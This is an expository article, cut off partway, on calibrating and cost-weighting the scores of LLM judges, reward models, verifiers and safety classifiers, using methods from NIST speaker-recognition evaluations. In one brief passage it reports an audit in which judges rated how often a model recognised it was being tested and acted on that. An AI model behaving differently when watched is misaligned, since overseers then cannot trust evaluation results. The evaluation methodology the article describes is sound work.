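# Calibration and cost-sensitive scoring for language model judges and reward graders

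## What graders produce and the two errors they make

Developers of large language models need to score far more text than people have time to read, so most scores now come from other models or programs. A *grader* is any model or program that scores a language model's output. The term also covers filters that screen users' messages, since they work the same way. A grader's mistakes matter because its score may be used to reward a model in training or to decide whether a reply reaches the user.

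Engineers who build speaker-recognition systems, which detect a known voice in a recording, faced a similar problem earlier. They learned to check separately whether a detector's scores rank cases correctly and whether the numerical values can be trusted as they stand. They also assigned an explicit penalty to each kind of mistake.

### The kinds of grader

An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted or trained to assess responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one response and returns a rating, such as an integer from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two responses to the same question and picks the better one. In reference-guided scoring, it also receives a trusted answer, which helps with factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

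Output formats vary between studies. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used ratings from 0 to 100, and also pairwise comparisons in which the judge chose A, B or a tie and rated its confidence. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had some judges name a winner and others score both responses, with the higher score winning. A third group of judges chose from a five-step scale, from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B.

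A *reward model* gives a response a single number. Developers usually start from an existing language model and train it on human preferences between pairs of answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes the standard construction, in which a linear layer converts the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into the reward. The reward can be any real number, and a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) therefore compared one such model's scores for rival responses but did not use the raw scores in any measure that needs a probability. A newer variant asks the language model whether the response is good and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward, which at least keeps it between 0 and 1.

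Some reward models, usually called *process reward models*, score each step of a solution as well as, or instead of, the finished answer. Their output is a list of numbers, which gives more information than a single score, but *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that such models are hard to train and can need several passes over one response.

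A *verifier* decides whether an answer is correct and normally outputs 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts verifiers by how they check. Answer checkers extract the final answer and compare it with a trusted one, as text, as a number within some margin, or as an equivalent formula. Execution-based checkers run what the model wrote, for instance by running unit tests on a program. Model-based verifiers are LLM judges used as verifiers, and they read the response alongside a reference.

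A *safety classifier* reads a prompt, a post or a reply and flags it or lets it pass. It may be a small dedicated model or a general-purpose model prompted for the task. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) studies the second kind, an LLM judge whose system prompt instructs it to output 1 for "block" and 0 for "pass".

Graders can often provide a number that is more fine-grained than their verdict. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked a range of models to choose between flagging and not flagging each of about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, and recorded two such numbers where possible. The first was the *token probability*. Before a model prints an option's label, it assigns a probability to each label, and Hu rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one. The second was a *stated confidence*, a figure from 1 to 10 that the model writes as part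 of its answer. The two numbers are produced differently and can disagree, and sometimes only one is available. OpenAI's interface hides token probabilities for gpt-5.4-mini, so Hu could record only its verdicts and stated confidence. JEV, the commercial judge that Li and colleagues tested, returns a probability for every permitted label but no text, so it gives no stated confidence.

The probability that an item is harmful is easy to confuse with the probability that the verdict is right. If a classifier gives an item a 0.1 probability of being harmful and passes it, its confidence in that verdict is 0.9.

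### Where the scores go

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and an algorithm makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Under one popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model answers the same question several times. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a verifier accepts two answers out of eight, each accepted answer gets about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. The verifier's yes-or-no verdicts must be converted to numbers for this calculation, whereas a reward model produces numbers from the start, and the gaps between them affect the training.

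*Best-of-N* selection, which picks the highest-scoring of several answers, requires less of a grader because only the order of the candidates matters.

Developers also average scores to rank models, as Anthropic does in its behavioral audits. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, an investigator model probed each tested model in about 4,100 sessions, and a separate judge model scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, with 10 as the top score. The averages depend heavily on which scenarios Anthropic chose, and the company calls the scores "valuable primarily for comparing models".

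Blocking requires a yes-or-no decision on every message. Release decisions are also yes or no, but people make them, and grader scores are only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" alignment evaluations that come before any internal use of a model, and reports the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. It also says that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its own, partly because the graders have changed.

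A cutoff can turn ratings into a yes-or-no count. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes an example from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge rated each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and acted on that. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts were rated 6 or more. A cutoff of 5 or 7 could have given a different percentage from the same ratings.

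### The detection trial

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run speaker-recognition evaluations since 1996. Their basic unit is the *trial*, which NIST (2024) defines as a test recording together with sample speech from one known person. The system must determine whether that person is present in the test recording. It must treat each trial independently and return a *log-likelihood ratio*, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is if the person is present than if they are absent. Zero means the evidence is equally likely either way, and larger positive values mean stronger evidence that the person is present.

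Checking a mathematics answer has the same structure. The problem and its reference solution correspond to the known voice, and the new response corresponds to the test recording. The grader decides whether the answer is correct rather than whether the voice is the same.

The vocabulary of speaker recognition fits other grading jobs less well. People can reasonably disagree about which of two essays is more helpful, whereas whether two recordings share a speaker is a matter of fact. A pairwise comparison also has no natural case to detect. We could choose "the first response is better" as the case, but if the order is random, it will be true about half the time, and the two possible mistakes will usually be equally serious. The vocabulary is most useful where the two answers mean quite different things, such as correct and incorrect, or harmful and harmless.

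The *target* is the case the grader is meant to detect, which is a correct answer for a verifier and a harmful message for a safety classifier. A safety classifier therefore "accepts" a target by blocking it. A *miss* is rejecting a target, and a *false alarm* is accepting a non-target. Writers on verifiers usually call these errors false negatives and false positives. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* reports a missed-attack rate, which is the miss rate, and a benign pass rate, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

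A grader that outputs a number also needs a *threshold*, the score at which rejection turns into acceptance. Raising it produces fewer false alarms and more misses. Anthropic disclosed such a choice when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that the company "tuned conservatively", knowing they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but that figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it is not a false-alarm rate.

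The last term is the *target prior*, the share of targets expected where the grader will be used. It often differs from the share in the test set. The overall error rate is the prior times the miss rate, plus (one minus the prior) times the false-alarm rate. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (2021) therefore answers that the number depends on the user's prior as well as on the verifier. The tutorial adds that no system can work out the prior from the recordings, because it depends only on the application.

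### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

Two models in Hu's benchmark show why the separate rates matter. Qwen2.5-32B was right on 86.4% of items and gpt-5.4-mini on 85.6%, a difference of about eleven items, which is too few to choose between them. The table applies their miss and false-alarm rates to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign items.

| Grader | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, passed (misses) | Benign, flagged (false alarms) | Benign, passed | All errors |
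|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 913 | 87 | 186 | 814 | 273 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 806 | 194 | 97 | 903 | 291 |

The two graders make a similar total number of errors, but Qwen2.5-32B raises nearly twice as many false alarms, while gpt-5.4-mini lets through more than twice as much harmful content.

Which grader makes fewer errors depends on the prior, the share of messages that are harmful. If 1% of 10,000 messages are harmful, then at the same error rates Qwen2.5-32B makes about 1,850 errors and gpt-5.4-mini about 980, nearly all of them false alarms. If an earlier filter has already picked out 10,000 suspicious messages and 90% of them are harmful, Qwen2.5-32B makes about 970 errors and gpt-5.4-mini about 1,840.

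The better choice can change again depending on how harmful each kind of error is. In the stream with 1% harmful messages, Qwen2.5-32B catches about 11 harmful messages that gpt-5.4-mini would pass, but it raises about 880 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if letting one harmful message through is worse than blocking about 82 harmless ones. That is probably false for a filter against insults but may well be true for one against help with biological weapons. Speaker-recognition evaluations combine the two error rates, the prior and the weight given to each error into a single figure, the detection cost.

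These calculations assume that the benchmark's error rates carry over to live traffic, which is doubtful. Hu found that both rates vary between datasets. One of the seven datasets consists of prompts that look dangerous but often are not, whereas ordinary traffic contains plenty of messages that no classifier would flag. Hu also ran each of these two models only once and left both out of the main ranking. Still, the difference in the direction of their errors is far too large to be chance, and other models in the benchmark lean further toward one type of error. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones.

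Sometimes there is no trade-off to weigh. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The rule-based checker wins on both counts, whatever the prior and the costs. (Rules do much worse elsewhere: on general science questions they recognize only 35% to 58% of correct answers.)

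The harm done by the LLM verifier's errors still depends on the prior, the share of answers that are correct. If the model in training solves one problem in ten, the verifier rewards about 84 correct answers and 302 wrong ones out of every 1,000 answers, so nearly 80% of the rewards go to wrong answers. Once the model solves nine in ten, about 96% of the rewards go to correct answers.

### Discrimination and calibration

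Each row of the table describes a grader at one fixed threshold. If the grader outputs a number, its owner can change the threshold, and two more properties matter.

*Discrimination* is how well the scores separate targets from non-targets, whatever their scale. Doubling every score, or adding seven to it, does not change discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a grader is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives a 0.9 probability of being correct will be correct.

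A grader can be good at discrimination or calibration without being good at both. One that gives every correct answer 0.52 and every wrong answer 0.51 discriminates perfectly, but its scores are almost useless as probabilities. One that gives every answer 0.5 on a balanced test set is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Radharapu and colleagues write that, for LLM judges, telling right verdicts from wrong ones and assigning them the correct probability are complementary tasks, and that success at one does not imply success at the other.

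Best-of-N selection only requires a grader to rank responses correctly. A filter with a fixed purpose and steady traffic can also work without calibration, because its owner can choose the best threshold using labelled examples. Calibration is more useful when the prior or the costs change. The log-likelihood ratio that NIST asks for excludes both and measures only the strength of the evidence, so each user can calculate a threshold for their own application without collecting new labels. The question is how close LLM judges and reward models come to that standard, and which training and safety decisions would improve if they met it.

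## How speaker-recognition evaluations price errors

*The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven teams from 26 sites took part. The teams ran their systems on NIST's recordings and returned a log-likelihood ratio for each trial rather than a decision. NIST then applied a threshold to the scores, counted the misses and false alarms, and converted them into a cost. NIST sets the threshold by a formula and does not adjust it for individual systems, so a system's cost depends on its calibration as well as its discrimination.

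### The detection cost

The cost has three parameters: the cost of a miss (Cmiss), the cost of a false alarm (Cfa) and the target prior (π). If a system misses a share Pmiss of the target trials and accepts a share Pfa of the non-target trials, then

detection cost = Cmiss × π × Pmiss + Cfa × (1 − π) × Pfa

This is the overall error rate from the previous section, with each kind of error weighted by its cost. Correct decisions have zero cost. Brümmer and de Villiers (2011) note in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, a guide to software for calibrating and testing such systems, that this restriction loses no generality. If catching a target also has a cost, such as a reviewer's time, Cmiss is the cost of missing the target minus the cost of catching it.

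NIST (2010), the plan for that year's evaluation, states that the prior in the formula is "definitely not the same" as the share of targets in the test set. The two need not match, because Pmiss depends only on target trials and Pfa only on non-target trials. An evaluator can include enough targets to measure the miss rate and still calculate the cost for an application where targets are rare.

Raw detection costs are hard to read. With a prior of 0.01 and both costs at 1, a useless system that rejects everything has a cost of only 0.01. NIST therefore divides by the cost of the best decision anyone could make without listening to the recordings, which is either to reject every trial or to accept every trial, whichever is cheaper. When targets are rare, rejecting everything is cheaper and costs Cmiss × π. Dividing by that gives

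normalized cost = Pmiss + β × Pfa, where β = (Cfa / Cmiss) × (1 − π) / π

A perfect system scores 0 and a system that rejects everything scores 1, so a score above 1 is worse than rejecting everything. The factor β weights false alarms relative to misses. At β = 99, one percentage point of false alarms adds as much to the score as 99 percentage points of misses.

In 2024, NIST set both costs to 1 and used two priors, 0.01 and 0.005, which give β = 99 and β = 199. The main score is the average of the normalized costs at the two priors. The table compares two invented detectors at β = 99.

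| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Average of the two rates | Normalized cost | Errors in 100,000 trials with 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 0.199 | 199 |
| Detector B | 5% | 1% | 3% | 1.04 | 1,040 |
| Reject everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1 | 1,000 |

Detector B has the lower average error rate but is slightly worse than no detector. Its 1% false-alarm rate over 99,000 trials produces 990 false alarms, which outweigh the 950 targets it finds.

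The same calculation can be applied to the two safety classifiers from the previous section. In a stream with 1% harmful messages and equal costs for both kinds of error, gpt-5.4-mini has a normalized cost of 9.8 and Qwen2.5-32B has one of 18.5, so both do far worse than a filter that passes everything. Hardly anyone would consider the costs equal, but gpt-5.4-mini is better than no filter only if letting one harmful message through is at least as bad as blocking about 12 harmless ones, and Qwen2.5-32B only if it is at least as bad as blocking about 20.

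For the audio track, NIST divides the trials into eight partitions according to the speaker's sex, whether the two recordings come from the same type of source (telephone or video), and whether they are in the same language. It calculates the cost in each partition and averages the eight results with equal weight, so a system cannot get a good score by doing well only on the most common kind of trial.

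### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a system gives a trial the score s. If we reject the trial, the expected cost is the probability that it is a target, given s, times Cmiss. If we accept it, the expected cost is the probability that it is a non-target, given s, times Cfa. We should accept when accepting is no more expensive than rejecting:

P(target | s) × Cmiss ≥ P(non-target | s) × Cfa

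Dividing both sides by P(non-target | s) × Cmiss turns this into a condition on the odds:

P(target | s) / P(non-target | s) ≥ Cfa / Cmiss

By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the score equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before seeing it, which are π / (1 − π). Moving the prior odds to the right-hand side gives

likelihood ratio ≥ (Cfa / Cmiss) × (1 − π) / π

The right-hand side is β again, so if we take logarithms, we should accept a trial when its log-likelihood ratio is at least ln β, which engineers call the *Bayes threshold*. For the two 2024 priors, the thresholds are ln 99 (about 4.60) and ln 199 (about 5.29).

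These thresholds are high. The sample output file in NIST's plan contains a score of 0.79, which means the evidence is about 2.2 times as likely if the person is present as if they are absent. With a prior of 0.01, that raises the probability of a target from 1% to only about 2.2%, so rejecting the trial is clearly right. The probability reaches one half at a score of 4.60, which is the threshold when both kinds of error are weighted equally.

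The derivation assumes that the scores really are log-likelihood ratios. A reward model's raw scores, for example, have no particular relation to ln β.

### One number for each application

The threshold depends on Cmiss, Cfa and π only through β, so many different applications share a threshold. Brümmer and de Villiers use this to replace the three parameters with one, the *effective prior*:

effective prior = π × Cmiss / (π × Cmiss + (1 − π) × Cfa)

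The effective prior is the prior that would give the same threshold if both errors cost 1. If 1% of the messages in a stream are harmful and a filter's owner considers one miss as bad as 20 false alarms, the filter's effective prior is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.99), or about 0.17. Its threshold is about 1.60, the same as for a filter with equal costs on a stream in which 17% of messages are harmful.

Replacing the three parameters with the effective prior scales every system's detection cost by the same factor, so the ranking of systems stays the same. An evaluator can therefore see how a system would perform across all possible applications by varying one number instead of three.

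### Actual and minimum cost

The *actual cost* is the cost at the Bayes threshold. NIST also reports a *minimum cost*, which is the lowest cost that any threshold could have given on the test data. Finding that threshold requires the correct labels, so no user could have known it in advance. The difference between the two costs shows how much the system lost because its scores were on the wrong scale.

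Detector B's actual cost is 1.04, and its only problem may be that its scores are too high. If a higher threshold would give it the error rates of detector A, its minimum cost is at most 0.199, and subtracting a constant from every score would fix the problem. If no threshold lowers its cost much, the detector itself needs improving.

*The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, by Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, reports a gap of this size in one of the team's own systems. After the evaluation, the team compared several ways of calibrating its best single model. Two of them gave almost the same minimum cost, 0.379 and 0.374, but the first had an actual cost of 1.04, which is worse than rejecting every trial, while the second had a respectable 0.395.

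The two versions differed only in the data used to fit the calibration. NIST had supplied recordings of 20 speakers for development, and the team had adapted the final, voice-comparing stage of the system to them. In the bad version, the team fitted the calibration to scores for the same 20 speakers. The system's equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent) was 2.6% on these speakers, against 4.3% in the evaluation, so the calibration overstated the strength of the evidence. In the good version, the team adapted the system to ten speakers and scored the other ten, then swapped the groups. During the evaluation, the team had not known which scores to trust, and it submitted a blend of calibrations that gave an actual cost of 0.457.

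Calibration also affects how systems compare. In the condition that allowed any training data, the main submission of Villalba and colleagues, from Johns Hopkins and MIT, had a minimum cost of 0.318 and an actual cost of 0.366. Another team's submission had a minimum cost of 0.380 and an actual cost of 0.387, according to *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24* (Cumani, Silnova and colleagues, 2025). The Johns Hopkins and MIT system was clearly better at telling voices apart, but miscalibration removed about two thirds of its lead.

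Overconfidence is more harmful than underconfidence. Brümmer and de Villiers simulated a detector whose true log-likelihood ratios they knew, then shifted or scaled the scores. Each distorted version did worse than deciding from the prior alone at some operating points, except the one with every score halved. Halving the true log-likelihood ratios makes the system depart from the default decision only when the evidence is far stronger than necessary. It misses some useful departures, but the ones it makes still help on average.

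The gap between actual and minimum cost can also understate a calibration problem. NIST computes the minimum cost using the single threshold that gives the lowest cost across all partitions. If scores run high in one partition and low in another, no single threshold suits both, so the minimum cost rises along with the actual cost. For a combination of their systems trained on restricted data, Villalba and colleagues found an overall gap of 0.011 (a minimum of 0.530 and an actual cost of 0.541). When they measured men and women separately, the gap was 0.071 for men and 0.024 for women.

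Cumani and colleagues had the same problem with recording sources. When they calibrated each combination of telephone and video recordings separately, the minimum cost of one of their classifiers fell from 0.430 to 0.397, although the classifier had not changed. A grader whose scores run high on code and low on essays could have the same problem, even if its overall gap is close to zero.

### The change of 2010

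The evaluations did not always require systems to submit only log-likelihood ratios. Until 2010, teams submitted a yes-or-no decision and a score for each trial, and the main cost depended on the decisions. The error costs and the prior had also stayed the same since 1997, with a cost of 10 for a miss, a cost of 1 for a false alarm and a prior of 0.01. Together, these values give an effective prior of about 0.092.

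In 2010 NIST set both costs to 1 and the prior to 0.001 for the test that nearly all participants had to take. That raised β from 9.9 to 999, so false alarms counted about a hundred times as much relative to misses as before. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% was enough to make a system about as bad as rejecting everything. Martin and Greenberg (2010), in *The 2010 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation (SRE10)*, reported at that year's workshop that the threshold that minimized a system's cost typically let through between 0.01% and 0.1% of non-target trials.

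A record 58 sites took part, but the teams were not ready for the change. Brümmer and de Villiers, who had competed, recalled that participants were at first "at a loss as to how to calibrate their systems". The systems' decisions now depended on the few non-target trials with the highest scores, and a set of recordings large enough for the old threshold contained hardly any such trials.

NIST had the same problem with its test. One standard subset, ordinary telephone calls, contained 29,665 non-target trials, so a system with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would make about three false alarms, too few to measure the rate reliably. The teams asked for more trials. Martin and Greenberg describe an extended test that paired every speaker with every other, which raised that subset to 408,950 non-target trials and the expected number of false alarms to about 41. A rule of thumb is that a reliable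 error rate needs at least 30 errors. The whole test grew from about 570,000 trials to 6.5 million.

The new costs seem to have changed what teams worked on. Greenberg, Martin and colleagues (2011), in *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation*, found lower false-alarm rates in many of the systems and suggested that the new measure may have helped to focus research on them. This evidence comes from a single year, in which the data also changed. Doddington (2012), in *The role of score calibration in speaker recognition*, gives intelligence work as the application that needs very few false alarms. He analyzed the calibration of several of the good 2010 systems and proposed a modified cost that would better represent calibration at low false-alarm rates.

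Two years later NIST (2012) made log-likelihood ratios compulsory and stopped collecting decisions. This alone would have changed little because, as Brümmer and de Villiers point out, a team that knows the one operating point in advance can find a good threshold on old data and shift all its scores until that threshold equals ln β. The team then gets the same cost as if it had submitted decisions, and its scores need not be calibrated at any other point. NIST therefore averaged the costs at two operating points, both to make the measure more stable and to reward good calibration over a wider range of scores. A shift now works only if the scores are also scaled correctly.

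| Evaluation | Cmiss | Cfa | Prior | Effective prior | β | Bayes threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2008 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.092 | 9.9 | 2.29 |
| 2010, core test | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 999 | 6.91 |
| 2012 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.01 and 0.001 | 99 and 999 | 4.60 and 6.91 |
| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 and 0.005 | 0.01 and 0.005 | 99 and 199 | 4.60 and 5.29 |

By this standard the 2024 test is less demanding than the 2012 one, since its two thresholds are only 0.7 apart instead of 2.3. A small gap between actual and minimum cost in 2024 is good evidence of calibration for scores around 5, but it is little evidence for scores near zero, where the threshold belongs when targets and non-targets are equally common and both errors cost the same. To cover the full range, Brümmer and de Villiers plot the normalized cost against the effective prior, or average the cost over all operating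 points into a single number, Cllr.

### How many errors to expect

A user can find out how well a system could do before calibrating it. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* gives an upper limit on the error rate. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, the user knows the prior, and both kinds of error have a cost of 1, the error rate is at most the smallest of the prior, one minus the prior, and the equal error rate.

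The first two limits hold because a calibrated system does at least as well as rejecting everything, which gives an error rate of π, or accepting everything, which gives 1 − π. The third holds because a threshold set where the miss rate and false-alarm rate both equal the equal error rate (EER) has an overall error rate of π × EER + (1 − π) × EER = EER, whatever the prior. The Bayes threshold is the best one for the given prior, so it does at least as well. The tutorial also shows that this limit is tight, because the error rate always reaches the EER at some prior.

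A verifier with an equal error rate of 5% will make at most 5 errors in a hundred trials if 30% of the trials are targets, at most one if 1% are, and at most two if 98% are. A grader of mathematics answers with the same equal error rate would stay within the 5% limit as its prior rose during training, provided that someone kept the prior up to date.

When the costs are unequal, the limit is the smallest of Cmiss × π, Cfa × (1 − π), and the cost at the threshold where Cmiss × Pmiss equals Cfa × Pfa.

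None of this holds for badly calibrated scores, whose error rate can in principle approach 100%. Even a verifier with a low equal error rate can make bad decisions when its inputs change. The tutorial describes a standard speaker verifier that was calibrated and then tested on three sets of recordings. On one set, which consisted of very clean speech, it separated the speakers almost perfectly, with an equal error rate of about 0.1%. But its actual error rate was far above both that figure and the rate from using the prior alone, because the calibration did not suit such clean recordings. A second verifier, trained on more varied data, was much better calibrated on all three sets.

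### Fixing the false-alarm rate instead

Many developers avoid stating costs and a prior. Instead, they collect scores for non-targets only, set the threshold so that, say, 1% of those scores exceed it, and report a 1% false-alarm rate for the system. The tutorial gives several arguments against this practice.

Its most persuasive argument is that the costs and the prior still matter when nobody states them. At β = 99, a seemingly cautious 1% false-alarm rate adds 0.99 to the normalized cost, even if the system misses no targets. At β = 1, where the two error rates count equally, the same rate may be much too strict. A badly chosen false-alarm rate does the same damage as a badly chosen prior or cost, and it is harder to notice.

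Suppose that the invented detectors A and B are really one detector at two thresholds. Moving from a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to one of 1% reduces misses by 5 percentage points and adds 0.9 points of false alarms, which is worthwhile only if β is below about 5.6. If 1% of cases are targets, a developer who prefers the 1% setting is treating one miss as at least as bad as 18 false alarms. That might be sensible, but the developer should know that the choice of threshold implies it.

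The tutorial also objects that the rate is exact only on the data used to set the threshold. On new data both error rates can change, and the developer has no single figure to show whether the system has become better or worse overall. The first point is weaker because, as the tutorial admits, no calibration method is guaranteed to work on unseen data. The second is fair, because a drop in misses and a rise in false alarms can't be combined into one figure without weighting each type of error.

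Finally, when the prior or the costs change, a user with log-likelihood ratios recalculates the threshold, ln β, while a user with a fixed false-alarm rate has no rule for picking a new rate.

The practice's one advantage, which the tutorial mentions in passing, is that non-targets are often easier to collect than targets. This matters more for some graders than for speaker verifiers. A filter against help with biological weapons will encounter very few genuine targets, and without examples of them nobody can measure the miss rate or fit a meaningful likelihood ratio. The filter's owner can measure the false-alarm rate with some confidence but must estimate the rest from invented attacks. Stating a prior and costs is still worthwhile, because it shows how low the false-alarm rate must be before the filter is worth running.

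## Separating discrimination from calibration

The detection cost requires a prior and a cost for each kind of error. Machine-learning researchers rarely choose these values and usually report accuracy or an F-score instead, although both metrics have costs built into them. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, was not aware of any field outside speech processing that used the expected cost as its standard measure.

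### The costs inside accuracy and the F-score

Accuracy is one minus the detection cost when both errors cost 1 and the prior is the share of targets in the test set. Balanced accuracy is one minus the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. It weights each error in inverse proportion to how common its class is, so if 1% of messages are harmful, one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms, a ratio that few people who report balanced accuracy would defend.

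The F-score is harder to interpret. The usual form, F1, is twice the number of targets found, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false alarms. Ferrer shows that one minus F1 equals the equal-cost detection cost divided by a quantity that grows with the share of items flagged. If two graders have the same detection cost, the one that flags more items gets the higher F-score, whether or not the extra flags are right.

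One of Ferrer's examples has 1,000 items, of which 100 are targets. Three classifiers each make 90 errors.

| Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 91% | 0.69 |
| 45 | 45 | 91% | 0.55 |
| 90 | 0 | 91% | 0.18 |

If both kinds of error have the same cost, the three classifiers are equally good, and each, with a normalized cost of 0.9, is only slightly better than rejecting everything. The owner of a filter against dangerous content may well prefer the classifier in the top row, but can express that preference directly by setting a higher cost for misses. An owner whose customers are annoyed when harmless messages are blocked may prefer the classifier in the bottom row, and F1 would give that owner the wrong ranking. F1 also changes with the share of targets, so values from two test sets with different shares are not comparable. An evaluator who uses the detection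 cost can apply the same prior to both sets.

One practical advantage of the F-score is that it doesn't require a count of correct rejections. This helps in tasks such as web search, where nobody can list everything the system rightly left out.

All these measures assess decisions. If a grader's users have different priors and costs, or do not know them yet, an evaluator needs to assess the scores themselves.

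### From a decision to a scoring rule

Suppose a grader gives an answer the probability q of being correct, and the user accepts the answer if q is at least some threshold t. This policy minimizes expected loss when a miss (rejecting a correct answer) has a loss of 1/t and a false alarm (accepting a wrong one) has a loss of 1/(1 − t). The expected loss is then q/t for rejecting and (1 − q)/(1 − t) for accepting, and the two are equal at q = t.

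We can now penalize the stated probability q by the loss from the decision it leads to. The penalty is 1/t if the answer is correct and q is below the threshold t, 1/(1 − t) if the answer is wrong and q is at least t, and zero otherwise.

This penalty is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. With a threshold of 0.8, a miss costs 1.25 and a false alarm costs 5. If the answer's true probability of being correct is 0.7, rejecting it has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1.25 = 0.875, and accepting it has an expected cost of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Stating 0.7 leads to rejection, while stating 0.9 leads to acceptance, which has the higher expected cost. Stating the true probability always leads to the best decision, so no other value can do better. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) constructs proper scoring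 rules in this way. Meteorologists worked on the same problem decades earlier because they needed to assess forecasts such as a 70% chance of rain.

Stating 0.1 would also have led to rejection, though, so a single threshold cannot distinguish 0.1 from 0.7. A proper scoring rule is *strict* if only the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. To get a strict rule, we can add up the penalties over all thresholds. A correct answer with the stated probability q is a miss at every threshold above q, and a wrong one is a false alarm at every threshold up to q. Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*, give each threshold a weight w(t) and write the total penalties as

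correct answer: ∫ from q to 1 of w(t)/t dt

wrong answer: ∫ from 0 to q of w(t)/(1 − t) dt

If every threshold has a weight of 1, the penalties are −ln q for a correct answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This is the *log loss*, which developers also use to train most classifiers. If each threshold t has a weight of 6t(1 − t), the penalties are 3(1 − q)² and 3q². Dividing these by 3 gives the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong).

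The Brier score and the log loss weight thresholds differently, and the Brier score gives almost no weight to those near 0 and 1. If the probability a grader gives a correct answer falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, while the log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9. In a simulation, Ferrer and Ramos compared an overconfident classifier with a perfectly calibrated one that had a harder task. Both had the same log loss, but the overconfident classifier had the better Brier score because its worst errors were at the extremes. They recommend the log loss for high-stakes uses.

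A single wrong answer with a stated probability of 1 makes the average log loss infinite. An LLM judge that can write "100% confident" will eventually do so for a wrong answer. The evaluator then has to cap the probabilities at, say, 0.99 or 0.999, and the result depends on the cap. A single mislabeled test item can cause the same problem.

### One number for all operating points

Cllr, the *log-likelihood-ratio cost*, applies the log loss to log-likelihood ratios. An evaluator converts each log-likelihood ratio ℓ to the probability it implies at even odds, 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)), and calculates the log loss with logarithms to base 2. The targets and the non-targets each contribute half of the total:

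Cllr = ½ × (average over targets of log₂(1 + e^(−ℓ))) + ½ × (average over non-targets of log₂(1 + e^ℓ))

A grader that always gives a log-likelihood ratio of zero has a Cllr of 1, and a perfect grader's Cllr approaches 0. Cllr has no upper limit. The share of targets in the test set does not affect it, since the formula averages each class separately.

Even odds appear in the formula, but Cllr covers every operating point. Let x be the log-odds of the effective prior, so that the Bayes threshold is −x, and let E(x) be the error rate at that threshold with both costs set to 1. A target with the log-likelihood ratio ℓ is a miss wherever x is below −ℓ, and each such miss adds the effective prior, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), to the total. Integrating this from −∞ to −ℓ gives ln(1 + e^(−ℓ)), which is the target term in Cllr apart from the base of the logarithm. The same steps work for non-targets, so

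Cllr = 1 / (2 ln 2) × ∫ E(x) dx, over all x

Brümmer and de Villiers give the same integral and leave the constant unspecified.

In practice, effective priors contribute very unequally to this average. A grader that always gives zero has an error rate equal to the effective prior or one minus it, whichever is smaller, so its errors are rare at the extremes. About 85% of its Cllr comes from effective priors between 0.1 and 0.9, and less than 1% comes from those below 0.01. A well-calibrated grader could be useless at the operating points NIST chose for 2024, which have effective priors of 0.01 and 0.005, and this would add less than 0.01 to its Cllr. A filter for very rare messages should therefore be judged by its detection cost at the relevant operating point, while Cllr is more suitable for a grader with many uses.

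### Pooling eight scores

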